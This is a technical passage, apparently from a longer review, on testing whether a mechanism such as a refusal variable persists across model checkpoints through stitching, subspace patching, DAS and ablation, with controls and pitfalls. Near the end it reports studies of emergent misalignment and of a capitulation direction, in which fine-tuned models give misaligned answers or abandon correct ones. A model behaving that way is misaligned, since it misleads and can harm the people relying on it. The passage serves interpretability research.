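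The theorem assumes squared-error loss and a linear map. Its bound can be very loose for a deep network because the sensitivities of successive layers can multiply. Insulla and colleagues describe the result as a bound in terms of kernel alignment, the family of measures that includes CKA. However, E measures how well the sender's activations predict the receiver's, without dividing by the total variance, and is not the same as CKA.

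In the three-coordinate example, E is 1 because the best linear map recovers everything except the third coordinate, which has a variance of 1. If the receiver outputs that coordinate as its refusal score, κ is 1 and R is 0, so the joined network's squared error can be as high as 1. An error of 1 is no better than giving every prompt the average score, so the theorem allows complete failure here even though CKA is 0.9999.

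Insulla and colleagues point out that aligned representations can be stitched, but that successful stitching doesn't imply alignment. They also show that if only one linear layer follows the cut, the lowest error a stitch can reach is the sender's own lowest error, because the map can cancel the receiver's final layer and substitute the sender's. This helps explain why Smith and colleagues could classify photographs through the last layer of a birdsong network. At that depth, a stitch trained on task loss measures the sender's ability and reveals almost nothing about the receiver.

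### The layers that a stitch leaves out

Even a perfect stitch with the strictest map leaves out the sender's later layers. The copying and swapping networks described earlier had identical hidden layers, but one refused because of harm and the other because of a phrase. If the swapping network is the sender and the map is the identity, the joined network is exactly the copying network. The penalty is zero on every prompt in either direction, so neither stitch reveals the difference.

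When the later checkpoint is the receiver, a successful stitch shows that its later layers can use information the earlier checkpoint computed, though they may normally rely on other information. When the later checkpoint is the sender, success shows that it still carries information the earlier one can use, even if its own later layers no longer use it. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, the early layers from epoch 160 gave the epoch-80 network what it needed to classify the photographs. The test did not include the later layers from epoch 160, so it could not show whether they used the same features.

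## What does patching through the alignment map test?

Patching through the alignment map replaces only the part of the later checkpoint's activation that supposedly carries one variable. If the variable has kept its causal role, the later checkpoint's output should change as the hypothesised mechanism predicts. A stitch can't show which part of the activation the receiver uses, because it replaces everything the receiver gets at the cut.

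### The procedure

Suppose a researcher has found a direction v, of length 1, along which a middle layer of the earlier checkpoint records whether a request is harmful. The hypothesis is that both checkpoints compute this variable and refuse when it is high. The test has six steps:

1. Fit the rotation Q from the earlier checkpoint's activations to the later one's on neutral inputs, such as ordinary web text, and freeze it.
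2. Choose pairs of inputs that differ in one variable, such as "How do I get into my locked car?" and "How do I get into my neighbour's locked car?" One input in each pair is the source and the other is the base.
3. Run the earlier checkpoint on the source and record its activation a.
4. Run the later checkpoint on the base as far as the same layer, where its activation is b.
5. Map a to aQ, and replace only the chosen subspace of b (a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent) with the same subspace of aQ.
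6. Run the rest of the later checkpoint. Check that its output changes as predicted and that nothing else does.

If P is the matrix that projects onto the chosen subspace, the patched activation is

b(I − P) + aQP.

For a single direction, the subspace is the line along the mapped direction u = Qᵀv. Since aQu = av, the formula becomes

b + (av − bu)uᵀ.

If the source sits at 2 along v and the base at −1 along u, the patch moves b by 3 along u and changes nothing at right angles to it. (Both positions are relative to the checkpoint's own average activation.)

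Freezing Q before looking at any refusals ensures that the map isn't fitted to them. In task-loss stitching, by contrast, the map is trained on the task itself and can learn to link a red patch to the digit 0. The neutral text used to fit Q should still vary in harmfulness. A map fitted only to recipes might map v to an arbitrary direction, so a broad, unlabelled sample that happens to include some harmful requests is safer.

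Pairs that differ in one variable make the prediction clear, but they can make the test too easy. If the source and base differ only in harm, replacing the whole activation would also pass the test. The researcher should therefore add pairs that also differ in other ways, such as language or topic, and check that the patch carries over only the harm.

### Scoring the patches

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA:

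IIA = patches that give the predicted output / all patches.

We predict the answer by running the hypothesised mechanism on the base input, with one variable set to the value it takes on the source input. If 170 of 200 patches produce the predicted answer, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 85%.

The choice of pairs affects what a score means. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, 2025) built one of their test sets so that the predicted output differed from the unpatched output in half the cases. On such a set, a patch that does nothing scores 50% if the network is otherwise accurate. Separate scores for patches that should change the output and patches that shouldn't would be clearer.

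IIA also measures only whether the network gives the predicted answer. A patch might produce the right refusal in the wrong language, or make the model worse at an untested task. Checking for side effects requires a separate measurement, such as how much the patch shifts the model's next-word probabilities on unrelated parts of its answer.

### Two coordinates that nearly always agree

Suppose the hidden state is (x₁, x₂), where each coordinate is +1 or −1 equally often and the two are equal on 99% of inputs. The earlier checkpoint outputs the sign of x₁, and the later one outputs the sign of x₂. For example, x₁ could represent whether a request is harmful, and x₂ whether it contains a phrase typical of harmful requests.

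The two checkpoints' hidden states are identical, so CKA is 1, the best rotation is the identity and the alignment error is 0. Their outputs agree on 99% of inputs. Yet changing x₁ from +1 to −1 in the state (1, 1) flips the earlier checkpoint's output but not the later one's. This intervention reveals the difference with one ordinary input, whereas a behavioural test would need an input from the 1% on which the outputs differ.

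The result depends on what the researcher patches. The table gives IIA for the hypothesis that the output is x₁. Each source input has the opposite x₁ from its base input.

| What the patch replaces | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ only | 100% | 1% |
| x₂ only | 0% | 99% |
| The whole hidden state | 100% | 99% |
| The direction between class averages | over 99.9% | 99% |

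Replacing the whole state hides the difference because it nearly always changes both coordinates at once, and a stitch hides it for the same reason. The later checkpoint scores 1% rather than 0% on the x₁ patch because its unchanged output happens to match the prediction on the 1% of base inputs with unequal coordinates.

The last row is more worrying, because researchers often find directions by subtracting averages. The average state is (1, 0.98) when x₁ is +1 and (−1, −0.98) when x₁ is −1, so the difference points almost along the diagonal. Patching in that direction from (−1, −1) into (1, 1) gives (−1.02, −0.98), which flips the output of both checkpoints. To isolate x₁, the researcher has to estimate the direction on a sample in which all four combinations of x₁ and x₂ are equally common, which makes the difference between the averages (2, 0).

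### Controls

A successful patch has several possible explanations besides a shared mechanism, and so does a failed one. Five controls help to separate them.

| Control | Expected result if the mechanism has persisted |
|---|---|
| Carry the same input's activation across checkpoints | The output doesn't change |
| Use a random rotation in place of Q | The variable doesn't transfer |
| Patch an unrelated subspace of the same size | The refusal decision doesn't change |
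| Patch within each checkpoint | The output changes as predicted in both |
| Patch from the later checkpoint into the earlier one, using Qᵀ | The output changes as predicted |

The same-input patch measures the damage that the map itself does. If mapping a harmless request's activation into the later checkpoint makes it refuse that request, a refusal after an ordinary patch means little. But this control works only if the two checkpoints already agree on the input. When they disagree, the same operation measures what training has changed. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use it this way in *Weight Patching* to study how fine-tuning teaches a language model to follow instructions. They replace one component's activation in the base model with the fine-tuned model's activation for the same input, then measure how much of the gap between the models this closes. They measure the gap using an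 internal direction associated with following instructions, not the model's written output. They also warn that a component can matter in such a test because it collects or amplifies signals from earlier layers, even if training stored the ability elsewhere.

A random rotation in 4,096 dimensions sends v to a direction whose cosine with u is typically about 0.016. This control may fail to transfer the variable just because activations hardly vary in most directions, which makes the patch tiny. A stricter version rotates randomly within the directions of highest variance, so that the patch has an ordinary size. For the same reason, the unrelated subspace should have the same variance as the chosen one.

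Patching within the earlier checkpoint shows whether v had a causal role there. If the patch through the map fails, patching along u in the later checkpoint with that checkpoint's own activations helps explain why. Suppose the earlier checkpoint represents harmful prompts as +1 and harmless ones as −1, while the later one uses +3 and −3 and refuses only above 2. A rotation can't enlarge the values, so patching from a harmful prompt in the earlier checkpoint sets the later checkpoint's variable to +1, and the model doesn't refuse. The patch within the later checkpoint sets it to +3 and causes a refusal, so the later checkpoint uses the variable, but at a different scale.

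As with stitching, the two directions test different halves of the later checkpoint. A patch into it tests whether its remaining layers still read the variable, and a patch out of it tests whether its early layers still compute the variable. In the earlier example where training replaced the refusal variable with noise, the remaining layers might still read that coordinate. A patch into the later checkpoint would then work, but a patch out of it would transfer only noise. In the two-coordinate example, the later checkpoint still computes x₁ but no longer reads it, so a patch out of it works and a patch into it fails. Patching in only one direction could therefore miss one of these changes.

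### Searching for the subspace

The procedure so far needs a direction to start from. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed, finds a subspace by testing its causal effects. The researcher writes down a hypothesised algorithm with named variables and works out what it would output if one variable took its value from another input. DAS then rotates the network's hidden states with a trainable matrix R, swaps the first k coordinates between two inputs, and rotates back. In the notation used above, with both activations now from the same network, the patched state is

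[bR(I − D) + aRD]Rᵀ,

where D is a diagonal matrix with k ones followed by zeros. Gradient descent adjusts R to make the algorithm's predicted outputs more likely, while the network's own weights stay fixed. The final IIA comes from new pairs of inputs.

Running DAS separately on two checkpoints doesn't show that they use the same variable. In the two-coordinate example, one could use ordinary inputs to test the hypothesis that the output is x₁. DAS can reach an IIA of 100% on the earlier checkpoint by choosing the x₁ direction, (1, 0), and 99% on the later one by choosing the x₂ direction, (0, 1). Both directions fit the hypothesis. But the alignment map is the identity, so it leaves the x₁ direction unchanged, at right angles to the direction DAS finds at the later checkpoint.

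### Model Alignment Search

Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, extends DAS to patches between networks. Each network gets its own trainable matrix, a rotation multiplied by a scaling factor. These matrices bring the relevant variable into the same k coordinates in both networks. A patch into network 2 from network 1 is then

[bR₂(I − D) + aR₁D]R₂⁻¹.

If the two networks have the same width, R₁R₂⁻¹ acts as an alignment map from network 1 to network 2, and the scaling factor allows for a variable that has grown or shrunk. Training uses patches in all four combinations (1 to 1, 1 to 2, 2 to 1 and 2 to 2), so the method already includes two of the controls. Grant reports the lowest IIA of the four. The patches within each network also make the matrices less likely to use information that a network contains but does not use.

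Grant tested the method mainly on small networks that count. In each trial, the network receives 1 to 20 object symbols and then a trigger, and must produce the same number of response symbols and stop. The networks had more than 99.99% accuracy, and a patched trial counted as correct only if every predictable symbol was right.

Most of the networks were gated recurrent units (GRUs), which carry a single hidden state from one symbol to the next. Patching between GRUs with different random seeds worked well for both the input embeddings and the hidden states. The RSA score for the embeddings was low, partly because it used rank correlation. With an ordinary correlation, the score was close to its maximum.

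By contrast, the hidden states of GRUs and two-layer transformers looked more similar under RSA and CKA than under patching. Earlier work had found that transformers solve this task by recomputing the count from the previous symbols at each step. Replacing the hidden state at one step therefore gives a GRU a new running count, but doesn't do so for a transformer. The low IIA reflects a difference in how the networks use the state, but it doesn't mean the transformer has no representation of number. Grant also describes a stepwise version that patches every position up to a chosen point, which can transfer information that a network gathers again from earlier positions at each step.

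The patches also needed a larger subspace than stitching did. DAS and Model Alignment Search could transfer the GRUs' behaviour using a four-dimensional subspace of their 128-dimensional hidden states, while stitching was nearly perfect with a rank-2 map, which passes on two dimensions. According to Grant, a stitch replaces the entire state, so it needs only one adequate activation for each behaviour and can build it from information that the sender does not use. But a subspace patch has to work alongside the rest of the base activation.

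### Comparing one variable across tasks

Model Alignment Search can also compare a single variable across networks trained on different tasks. Grant trained other GRUs to respond with the number of objects modulo 4, or rounded to the nearest multiple of 3. DAS found a count variable in each type of network, but patching the count between types was less accurate than patching it within a type, so the types apparently represent number in different ways.

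Another GRU worked through sums such as 3 + 4 = 7, 7 + 11 = 18. It tracked the number of remaining operations and the running total. The number of remaining operations aligned well with the count in the object-counting network, while the running total aligned less well. Part of this gap came from the range of values. The number of remaining operations never exceeded 10, and restricting the running total to values from 1 to 10 raised its score considerably, though not to the same level. The closer match for remaining operations makes sense, since both networks count down one step at a time when tracking what remains.

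The experiment closest to a comparison of checkpoints used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small open language model. Grant fine-tuned copies of it on either toxic or non-toxic text, with three random seeds for each, and patched between the models at all positions up to a chosen point. IIA was higher between toxic models than between toxic and non-toxic ones. For patches from non-toxic models, IIA did not differ significantly between non-toxic and toxic targets.

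This result is modest evidence that the models share a toxic mechanism. The experiment transferred all the information relevant to behaviour, rather than only a variable for toxicity, and the score measured how often the receiving model predicted the sender's next tokens. Two toxic models might score well partly because they tend to use the same words. A stricter test would find a toxicity variable in one model and check that patching it into another changes the tone of the second model's answer but not the subject.

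Model Alignment Search also trains its maps on the networks' outputs, so it lacks the main safeguard in the six-step procedure. Grant acknowledges that the method can't guarantee a patch excludes irrelevant activity. A researcher with two checkpoints could use the method to find a subspace, then repeat the patch with a rotation fitted only to neutral text. If both maps give the same result, training on outputs probably didn't create the connection.

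### When the map does the work

A sufficiently flexible map can make almost any hypothesis pass. In the two-coordinate example, we can describe each state by x₁ and the product x₁x₂ instead of by x₁ and x₂. This description loses no information, because multiplying its two numbers gives x₂. The state (1, 1) is still (1, 1) in the new description. If the researcher now changes x₁ to −1 and keeps the product at 1, the state in the original coordinates becomes (−1, −1).

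The later checkpoint's output flips, even though it still uses only x₂. Its IIA for the hypothesis that the output is x₁ rises from 1% to 99%. The network is the same as before, but the map has redefined what counts as changing only x₁.

Sutter and colleagues prove a general version of this result. For any algorithm and any network, there is an invertible map under which every patch agrees with the algorithm, provided that five assumptions hold:

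- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite strings of text are.
- No two inputs produce the same hidden state at any layer.
- At every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to place the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron left over in each layer.
- The network gives the correct answer to every input when nobody intervenes.

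Since each hidden state identifies its input, the map can compute the value that the algorithm's variable would have for that input and write it into a separate coordinate, keeping the rest of the information in the leftover neurons. After a swap, the inverse map returns a hidden state that leads to the output required by the algorithm. This construction does not depend on how the network itself gets from input to output.

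The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring numerical rounding, transformers with random weights almost certainly satisfy the assumption about distinct hidden states. But the theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples or that it would work on new ones.

### Perfect scores on untrained networks

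To find out whether such maps are learnable, Sutter and colleagues used reversible neural networks as alignment maps. The first task was to decide whether the answer to "does x₁ equal x₂?" is the same as the answer to "does x₃ equal x₄?", where each x is a list of four numbers. With linear maps, the IIA for an algorithm that computes both comparisons separately fell sharply at the third layer of a small trained network. With reversible networks as the maps, it was nearly perfect at every layer, which removed the apparent evidence about where the trained network stores the comparisons. The most complex map also achieved an IIA above 80% on untrained networks.

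They then tested Pythia language models on indirect object identification. The hypothesised variable was the order of the names. In "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", the answer is the first name, but it would be the second if Juana were giving the mango. Flexible maps produced nearly perfect IIA even in randomly initialised models, and in the main experiments this held for every size from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The two smallest models never learned the task even after full training, so the results include cases outside the theorem, which assumes that the network already solves the task.

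The flexible map no longer worked on the untrained 410-million-parameter model when the test sentences used names that hadn't appeared in the sentences used to fit the map. It still worked perfectly on the trained model, where a linear map also did reasonably well. The ordinary split had kept the sentences separate but allowed the names to overlap, which made the map look more general than it was. Memorised facts about particular names may therefore explain much of the success on untrained networks.

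### Why linear maps are a reasonable default

A linear map can't implement the construction in the proof, and a rotation is even more constrained. In the Pythia experiments, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while an eight-layer flexible map scored nearly perfectly throughout. We would expect the linear result if the map were finding something the model had learned. The structure of transformers is another reason to prefer linear maps. Their layers begin by multiplying their normalised input by a weight matrix, so they can easily extract a variable that lies along a direction.

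Sutter and colleagues find the pattern suggestive but have no formal argument that linear maps are right. Linear maps sometimes gave a higher IIA than the model's own accuracy, so they may also learn part of the task. Networks can also encode some variables nonlinearly, in which case a linear patch would fail even if the mechanism had persisted. A linear patch can still work for some curved arrangements. In the modular addition networks, the numbers lie on circles, but each circle lies in a plane, and a patch can replace the whole plane.

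For two checkpoints, fitting a rotation to neutral text and then freezing it avoids most of the problem, because the rotation isn't tuned to make the hypothesised mechanism succeed. Researchers can still mislead themselves by trying many subspaces and reporting the one that works, so the final score should use inputs that are new in every respect the search could have exploited. If a linear patch fails and a flexible one succeeds, researchers should also run the flexible map on an untrained network before concluding that the mechanism has persisted.

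### A patch through a silent pathway

Linear patches can also mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that a subspace patch can have the predicted effect by activating a "dormant parallel pathway". The patch combines information that has no effect on the output with a normally inactive part of the network that can affect the output.

For example, a network might have three coordinates, c₁, c₂ and c₃. On ordinary inputs, c₁ and c₃ both equal +1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones, while c₂ is always 0. The network refuses if c₃ + 2c₂ is positive. Its decision on ordinary inputs therefore depends only on c₃. Changing c₁ has no effect on the decision, and c₂ would affect it only if it were nonzero.

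We now patch along the diagonal between c₁ and c₂, from a harmful source (1, 0, 1) into a harmless base (−1, 0, −1). The source is further along the diagonal only because its c₁ is larger, but moving the base to the same position raises both c₁ and c₂ by 1, giving (0, 1, −1). Since −1 + 2 = 1, the network refuses. The opposite patch works too, so the diagonal has an IIA of 100%.

Patching c₁ or c₂ alone has no effect, because the network doesn't read c₁ and c₂ is 0 in both inputs. Patching the diagonal works only because it uses the difference in c₁ to set c₂ to a value that c₂ never normally has. Patching c₃, the direction the network uses, also gives an IIA of 100%, so IIA can't distinguish c₃ from the diagonal.

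This could create false evidence of persistence. Further training might move the refusal decision from c₃ to a new coordinate but leave the silent response to c₂ intact. The diagonal patch would then work on both checkpoints, even though refusal normally depends on a different coordinate in each. One safeguard is to split the chosen direction into the part along which ordinary activations vary and the part along which they don't, then patch each separately. Another is to avoid choosing the direction by its effect on the output. Even a frozen rotation can send part of v into a silent direction if the neutral inputs didn't determine where that part should go.

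Makelov and colleagues conclude that claims about a subspace need further evidence, not that subspace patching is unsuitable for interpretability. Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and others (a different group from the Wu and colleagues discussed earlier) replied in 2024. According to Sutter and colleagues, Zhengxuan Wu's group argued that the illusions may result from particular ways of evaluating the patches, and that what counts as an illusion depends on the definition of causality.

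If a cause is anything that changes the output when someone changes it, the diagonal is a cause of refusal. But whether a mechanism has persisted is a question about how the network produces its ordinary behaviour, and ordinary inputs never move the network along c₂. The diagonal therefore doesn't explain that behaviour, even if the patch reveals something about what the network could do.

### States that the network never produces

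The silent pathway is one example of a wider problem. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that patches often create states outside the range that the network normally produces. Suppose all the natural states for one class lie in a disc of radius r around the point (0, 0). Taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre and so outside the disc. With enough pairs, the same happens for almost any shape except a box with its sides parallel to the coordinate axes.

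In each of the three common kinds of intervention tested, including DAS, the patched states were further from the natural ones than two samples of natural states were from each other.

Moving activations outside their natural range doesn't always matter. The next layer may ignore the change, as in the examples where CKA fell but the output stayed the same. Later layers may also use only a variable's sign, so changing its size makes no difference. Grant and colleagues stress that the harm depends on the claim. A change that is harmless to a claim about the final output may invalidate a claim about what happens between the patch and the output.

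Their example of a harmful case is a small network with four inputs and three ReLU neurons. It assigns an input to class A if the neurons' total output is positive, and to class B otherwise. The natural states in each class are as follows.

| Class | Natural states | Outputs of the three neurons |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25, 0, 0 |
| A | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0, 0.5, 0 |
| B | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |
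| B | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0 |

The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to either class-B state makes the network choose A. For the state (0, 0, 1, 0), the neurons now output 0, 0 and 0.5. The whole effect comes from the third neuron, which never responds to a natural input from either class, so the change to A doesn't show that the intervention found what separates the classes. When the patched state is moved to the nearest point between the two natural class-A states, the third neuron outputs 0 and the network no longer chooses A.

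An unnatural state can also cause errors that appear only in certain contexts. In an extended version of the network, a separate signal from the context can trigger a third class, C. With the patched state, the network outputs the predicted answer, A, when this signal is 0.7, but outputs C when it is 0.8, which wouldn't normally be enough to trigger C. A researcher who checked for other changes only in the first context would miss this. Step 6 of the procedure therefore needs a variety of contexts, though no test can cover them all.

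Grant and colleagues propose a way to keep patched states closer to natural ones. They average natural states that already have the combination of variable values the patch should produce. While searching for a subspace, they penalize patched states that are far from this average. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced the distance from natural states without lowering IIA. On artificial data with ten classes, training with the penalty alone cut the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, while IIA stayed above 99%. Subspaces that kept patched states closer to natural ones also tended to work better on groups of classes that the search hadn't used.

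A smaller distance makes silent pathways less likely but doesn't rule them out. Patching between checkpoints adds another source of unnatural states, because it copies any alignment error within the chosen subspace into the later checkpoint along with the variable. The researcher can compare each patched state with the later checkpoint's natural states for inputs with the same variable values, and look for neurons active only after the patch.

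However, a method that keeps every patch natural can miss differences between checkpoints. In the two-coordinate example, patching x₁ alone turns (1, 1) into (−1, 1), which occurs naturally on half a percent of inputs. If x₁ and x₂ were equal on every input, that state would never occur, and a method that allowed only natural states would have to change both coordinates together. It therefore could not show that one checkpoint reads x₁ and the other x₂. This limitation matters if the researcher expects the model to receive harmful requests without the phrase.

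## What does ablating a mapped direction add?

Ablating a mapped direction tests whether the later checkpoint needs the mapped state to produce a behaviour, while patching through the alignment map tests whether that state is enough to produce it. The two tests can give different results. Suppose the later checkpoint computes one signal for harm and another for a phrase typical of harmful requests, each either 0 or 1. If it refuses when either signal is 1, patching the harm signal into a harmless request causes a refusal, but removing that signal from a harmful request that contains the phrase does not stop the refusal. If it refuses only when both signals are 1, removing the harm signal stops the refusal, but patching it into a request without the phrase does not cause one.

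### Removing a direction

To ablate a mapped direction, a researcher carries v to the later checkpoint as Qᵀv, rescales the result to length 1 to get u, and replaces each activation h with

h − (h · u)u.

The new activation has no component along u and is otherwise unchanged. For example, if u = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (3, 1), then h · u = 2.6 and the new activation is (1.44, −1.08), which is perpendicular to u. The rescaling matters only if the map isn't a rotation. Without it, if u had length 2, the formula would subtract four times the component along u, leaving it three times as large with the opposite sign.

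Removing the direction at one layer may not be enough, because later layers can write the same information back. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) therefore removes a direction found at layer 40 from all 80 layers of a language model. The study had already shown that adding the direction could make the model's answers derail. Removing it reduced derailed answers from 21 of 50 to 9 in one test, and from 23 of 50 to 5 in a second test that used a direction fitted to the other half of the data. Removing a random direction instead left 19 and 23 derailed answers. Most of the behaviour, but not all of it, therefore depended on the direction.

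Setting the position along u to 0 can also do more than remove a variable. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, describe each ablation as a dose on a scale where 1 is the prompt's normal value, −1 is the value for a matching prompt of the opposite class, and 0 is the midpoint. Suppose harmful prompts sit at 5 along u and harmless ones at 3. Moving a harmful prompt to 0 gives it a dose of −4, far beyond the normal harmless value. Any fall in refusals might then come from the extreme value rather than the loss of the variable. Moving every prompt to the midpoint, 4, erases the difference between the classes and stays within the normal range. The formula becomes

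h − (h · u − 4)u.

### Three ablations at the later checkpoint

A drop in the behaviour is hard to interpret without knowing how large a drop was possible. The researcher can therefore run three separate ablations on the later checkpoint, at the same layers and on the same prompts, removing the mapped direction, the re-estimated direction, or a random direction matched for the variance it removes. The refusal rates below are invented.

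| Direction removed | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| Mapped | 60% |
| Re-estimated | 20% |
| Random, with matched variance | 88% |

The mapped direction lowers refusals by 30 percentage points, the re-estimated one by 70 and the random one by 2. After subtracting the random effect from both, the mapped direction accounts for

(30 − 2) / (70 − 2) = 28/68 ≈ 41%

of the available effect. With 200 independent prompts for each ablation, the 95% interval would run from about 30% to 52%. In practice, the researcher would repeat this with many random directions.

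As with patching, an unmatched random direction would be too weak a control. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) used random directions whose variance was within 20% of the probe direction's. Across 32 combinations of task and network, removing them reduced the network's above-chance accuracy by at most 0.4%. The amount of variance removed therefore cannot explain any larger drop from removing a probe's direction.

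The 41% is not the share of the mechanism that has persisted. Let r be the re-estimated direction and c the cosine between r and u. If an activation is a multiple s of r, removing u changes its position along r from s to

s(1 − c²).

At a cosine of 0.64, or an angle of about 50°, ablation would therefore remove 41% of the signal. If refusals fell in proportion, the example could describe a single variable that the map had placed 50° away from its new direction, or two variables, only one of which the mapped direction captured. But refusals often depend on a threshold, so a 41% loss of signal might stop all of them or none.

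In a fourth ablation, the researcher can remove only the part of the mapped direction u that is orthogonal to the re-estimated direction r. If refusals stay at 90%, u probably works only through its overlap with r. If they fall, u contains something that affects refusals and that r lacks.

The re-estimated direction is also an imperfect standard. A poor estimate can make the share exceed 100%, and the share is meaningless if removing the re-estimated direction does little more than removing a random one. Removing v from the earlier checkpoint is also useful, because if refusals stay the same, v was not necessary for refusal at that checkpoint.

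Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, compared the effects of removing a model's own misalignment direction and removing one from a related model. They studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly in general. One copy of Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct was fine-tuned on bad medical advice and another on insecure code. The medical copy gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction lowered this to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code copy's direction raised it to 15.28%.

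The researchers used no alignment map, and the two directions were nearly at right angles, with a cosine that averaged −0.04 across layers. The second ablation still more than tripled the rate, although one would expect it to have little effect. Removing an unrelated direction can evidently interfere with something that had been holding the behaviour back.

Other fine-tuned models have given the opposite result. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites earlier work in which ablating a misalignment direction from one fine-tuned model removed 90% and 78% of the misalignment in models fine-tuned from the same released model on other data. Li and colleagues' measurements suggest why the results differ. Their directions from medical and financial advice had an average cosine of 0.77, while directions from advice and from code were much less alike. A direction may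 transfer well between models with similar training data and badly between others, even if all show the same general behaviour.

### When removal changes nothing

Removing the mapped direction can have no effect even if the later checkpoint still uses the variable, because another part of the network may make up for the loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they removed one attention layer from a language model, another could compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar compensation for single attention heads across the whole range of text used in pretraining, although the amount varied from head to head.

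The indirect object task shows two ways this can happen. In GPT-2 Small, attention heads called name movers copy the correct name to the output. When researchers remove them, backup heads copy the name instead. Other heads normally lower the score of whatever name the model is about to predict, and they do this less when the name movers are gone. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the compensation to two of these suppressing heads.

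Ahmad and colleagues argue that such components act as counterweights that always oppose part of the signal, rather than switching on in response to damage, so their opposition disappears when the signal does. Suppose a direction adds 10 to the score for refusing and a counterweight that responds to it subtracts 4. Ablating the direction removes both contributions, so the score falls by 6 rather than 10. If later training made the counterweight subtract 8, the same ablation would lower the score by only 2, although the direction still contributed 10.

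To test this, they asked four instruction-tuned models whether statements were true. One or two neurons in each model accounted for slightly more than half of the effect on the answer. They gave these neurons different doses and measured the contributions of 81 later directions. The contributions of 68 directions changed reliably and roughly linearly with the dose. Of these, 52 opposed the signal and 16 reinforced it. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the contributions at two intermediate doses, with a median error of 9% of each direction's range.

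This is good evidence against a sudden switch within the normal range of activations. However, the researchers chose the later directions because they were linked to words such as "true" and "false", so the ratio of 52 to 16 may not hold for other directions.

Redundancy can also hide a variable's importance. Jiang gives the example of a hidden state (y, y), which stores the same value twice. If a probe reads the first coordinate and the researcher sets that coordinate to zero, the state becomes (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new probe can still read y from the second coordinate. If the network also uses the second coordinate, the ablation has no effect even though the network needs y.

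Jiang checked for this in small networks by training a new probe after each ablation. In one network that tracked whether a string contained an odd or even number of ones, the original probe was 98.7% accurate, and a new probe trained after the ablation was 98.8% accurate. Jiang then removed directions one after another, fitting a new probe each time, until probe accuracy fell to chance or the search reached 100 of the layer's 128 dimensions.

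On this task and another that required tracking rearrangements of three objects, removing one direction reduced above-chance accuracy by at most 4.9%. Removing all the directions found by the search reduced it by 78% to 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and network, while removing random subspaces of the same size reduced it by at most 3.9%. In the tenth combination, the average reduction was 46%, and one of the four networks lost no accuracy even though the search had reduced the accuracy of new probes nearly to chance. That network may have stored the variable nonlinearly, so even this more thorough ablation can give an ambiguous null result.

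*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports a similar contrast in Ouro, a language model that runs the same layers several times. Removing one concept's direction during the second pass left all 42 tested answers intact, because later passes recomputed the content. Removing ten directions during the same pass left only 6 of the 42 intact.

Researchers can carry a whole subspace through the alignment map in the same way as a single direction. If the columns of V are k directions of length 1 at right angles to one another, the mapped directions are the columns of U = QᵀV. For an activation h written as a row, the ablation is

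h − hUUᵀ.

The researcher then compares the effect of ablating the mapped subspace with the effects of ablating a re-estimated subspace and a random subspace, each with k dimensions. If ablating the mapped subspace has no detectable effect, the researcher should also fit a new probe to the later checkpoint's activations after the ablation. If the new probe can still decode the variable, the ablation has not shown that the model can function without that variable.

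Sometimes the mapped direction misses the variable and points where the later activations barely vary, as might happen with a map fitted only to recipes. Jiang found a similar problem in a pretrained network whose probe direction carried no more variance than a random one. In the study, a single-direction ablation is interpreted only if the direction carries at least three times the variance of an average random direction.

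### When removal does general damage

A large effect can be misleading too. A damaged model may stop refusing because it has stopped writing coherent answers. In Jiang's networks for tracking nested brackets, removing 100 random directions from a 128-dimensional layer reduced above-chance accuracy by 31% to 64%. The more directions an ablation removes, the more important it is to compare it with a random ablation of the same size.

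*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) uses another negative control, ablating a direction that had failed its validation tests. If that also changed the behaviour, ablation would probably be disrupting the model generally. The study compares behaviour only on questions that the model initially answers correctly both with and without the ablation. Otherwise, a change in how often the model gives up a correct answer might just reflect a change in how often its initial answer is correct.

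For directions mapped between models, *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tests three control directions:

- a random direction
- a direction at right angles to the mapped one
- a direction from the wrong layer or source model.

All the controls have the same length as the mapped direction. The study subtracts a fixed vector instead of projecting out a direction, and counts an effect as specific only if every control produces less than half of that effect. In the invented example, the mapped direction's effect would easily pass this test against the random direction, since the mapped direction lowers refusals by 30 points and the random one lowers them by 2. A direction for an unrelated concept, passed through the same map, would be a harder test because it would share any distortion that the map introduces.

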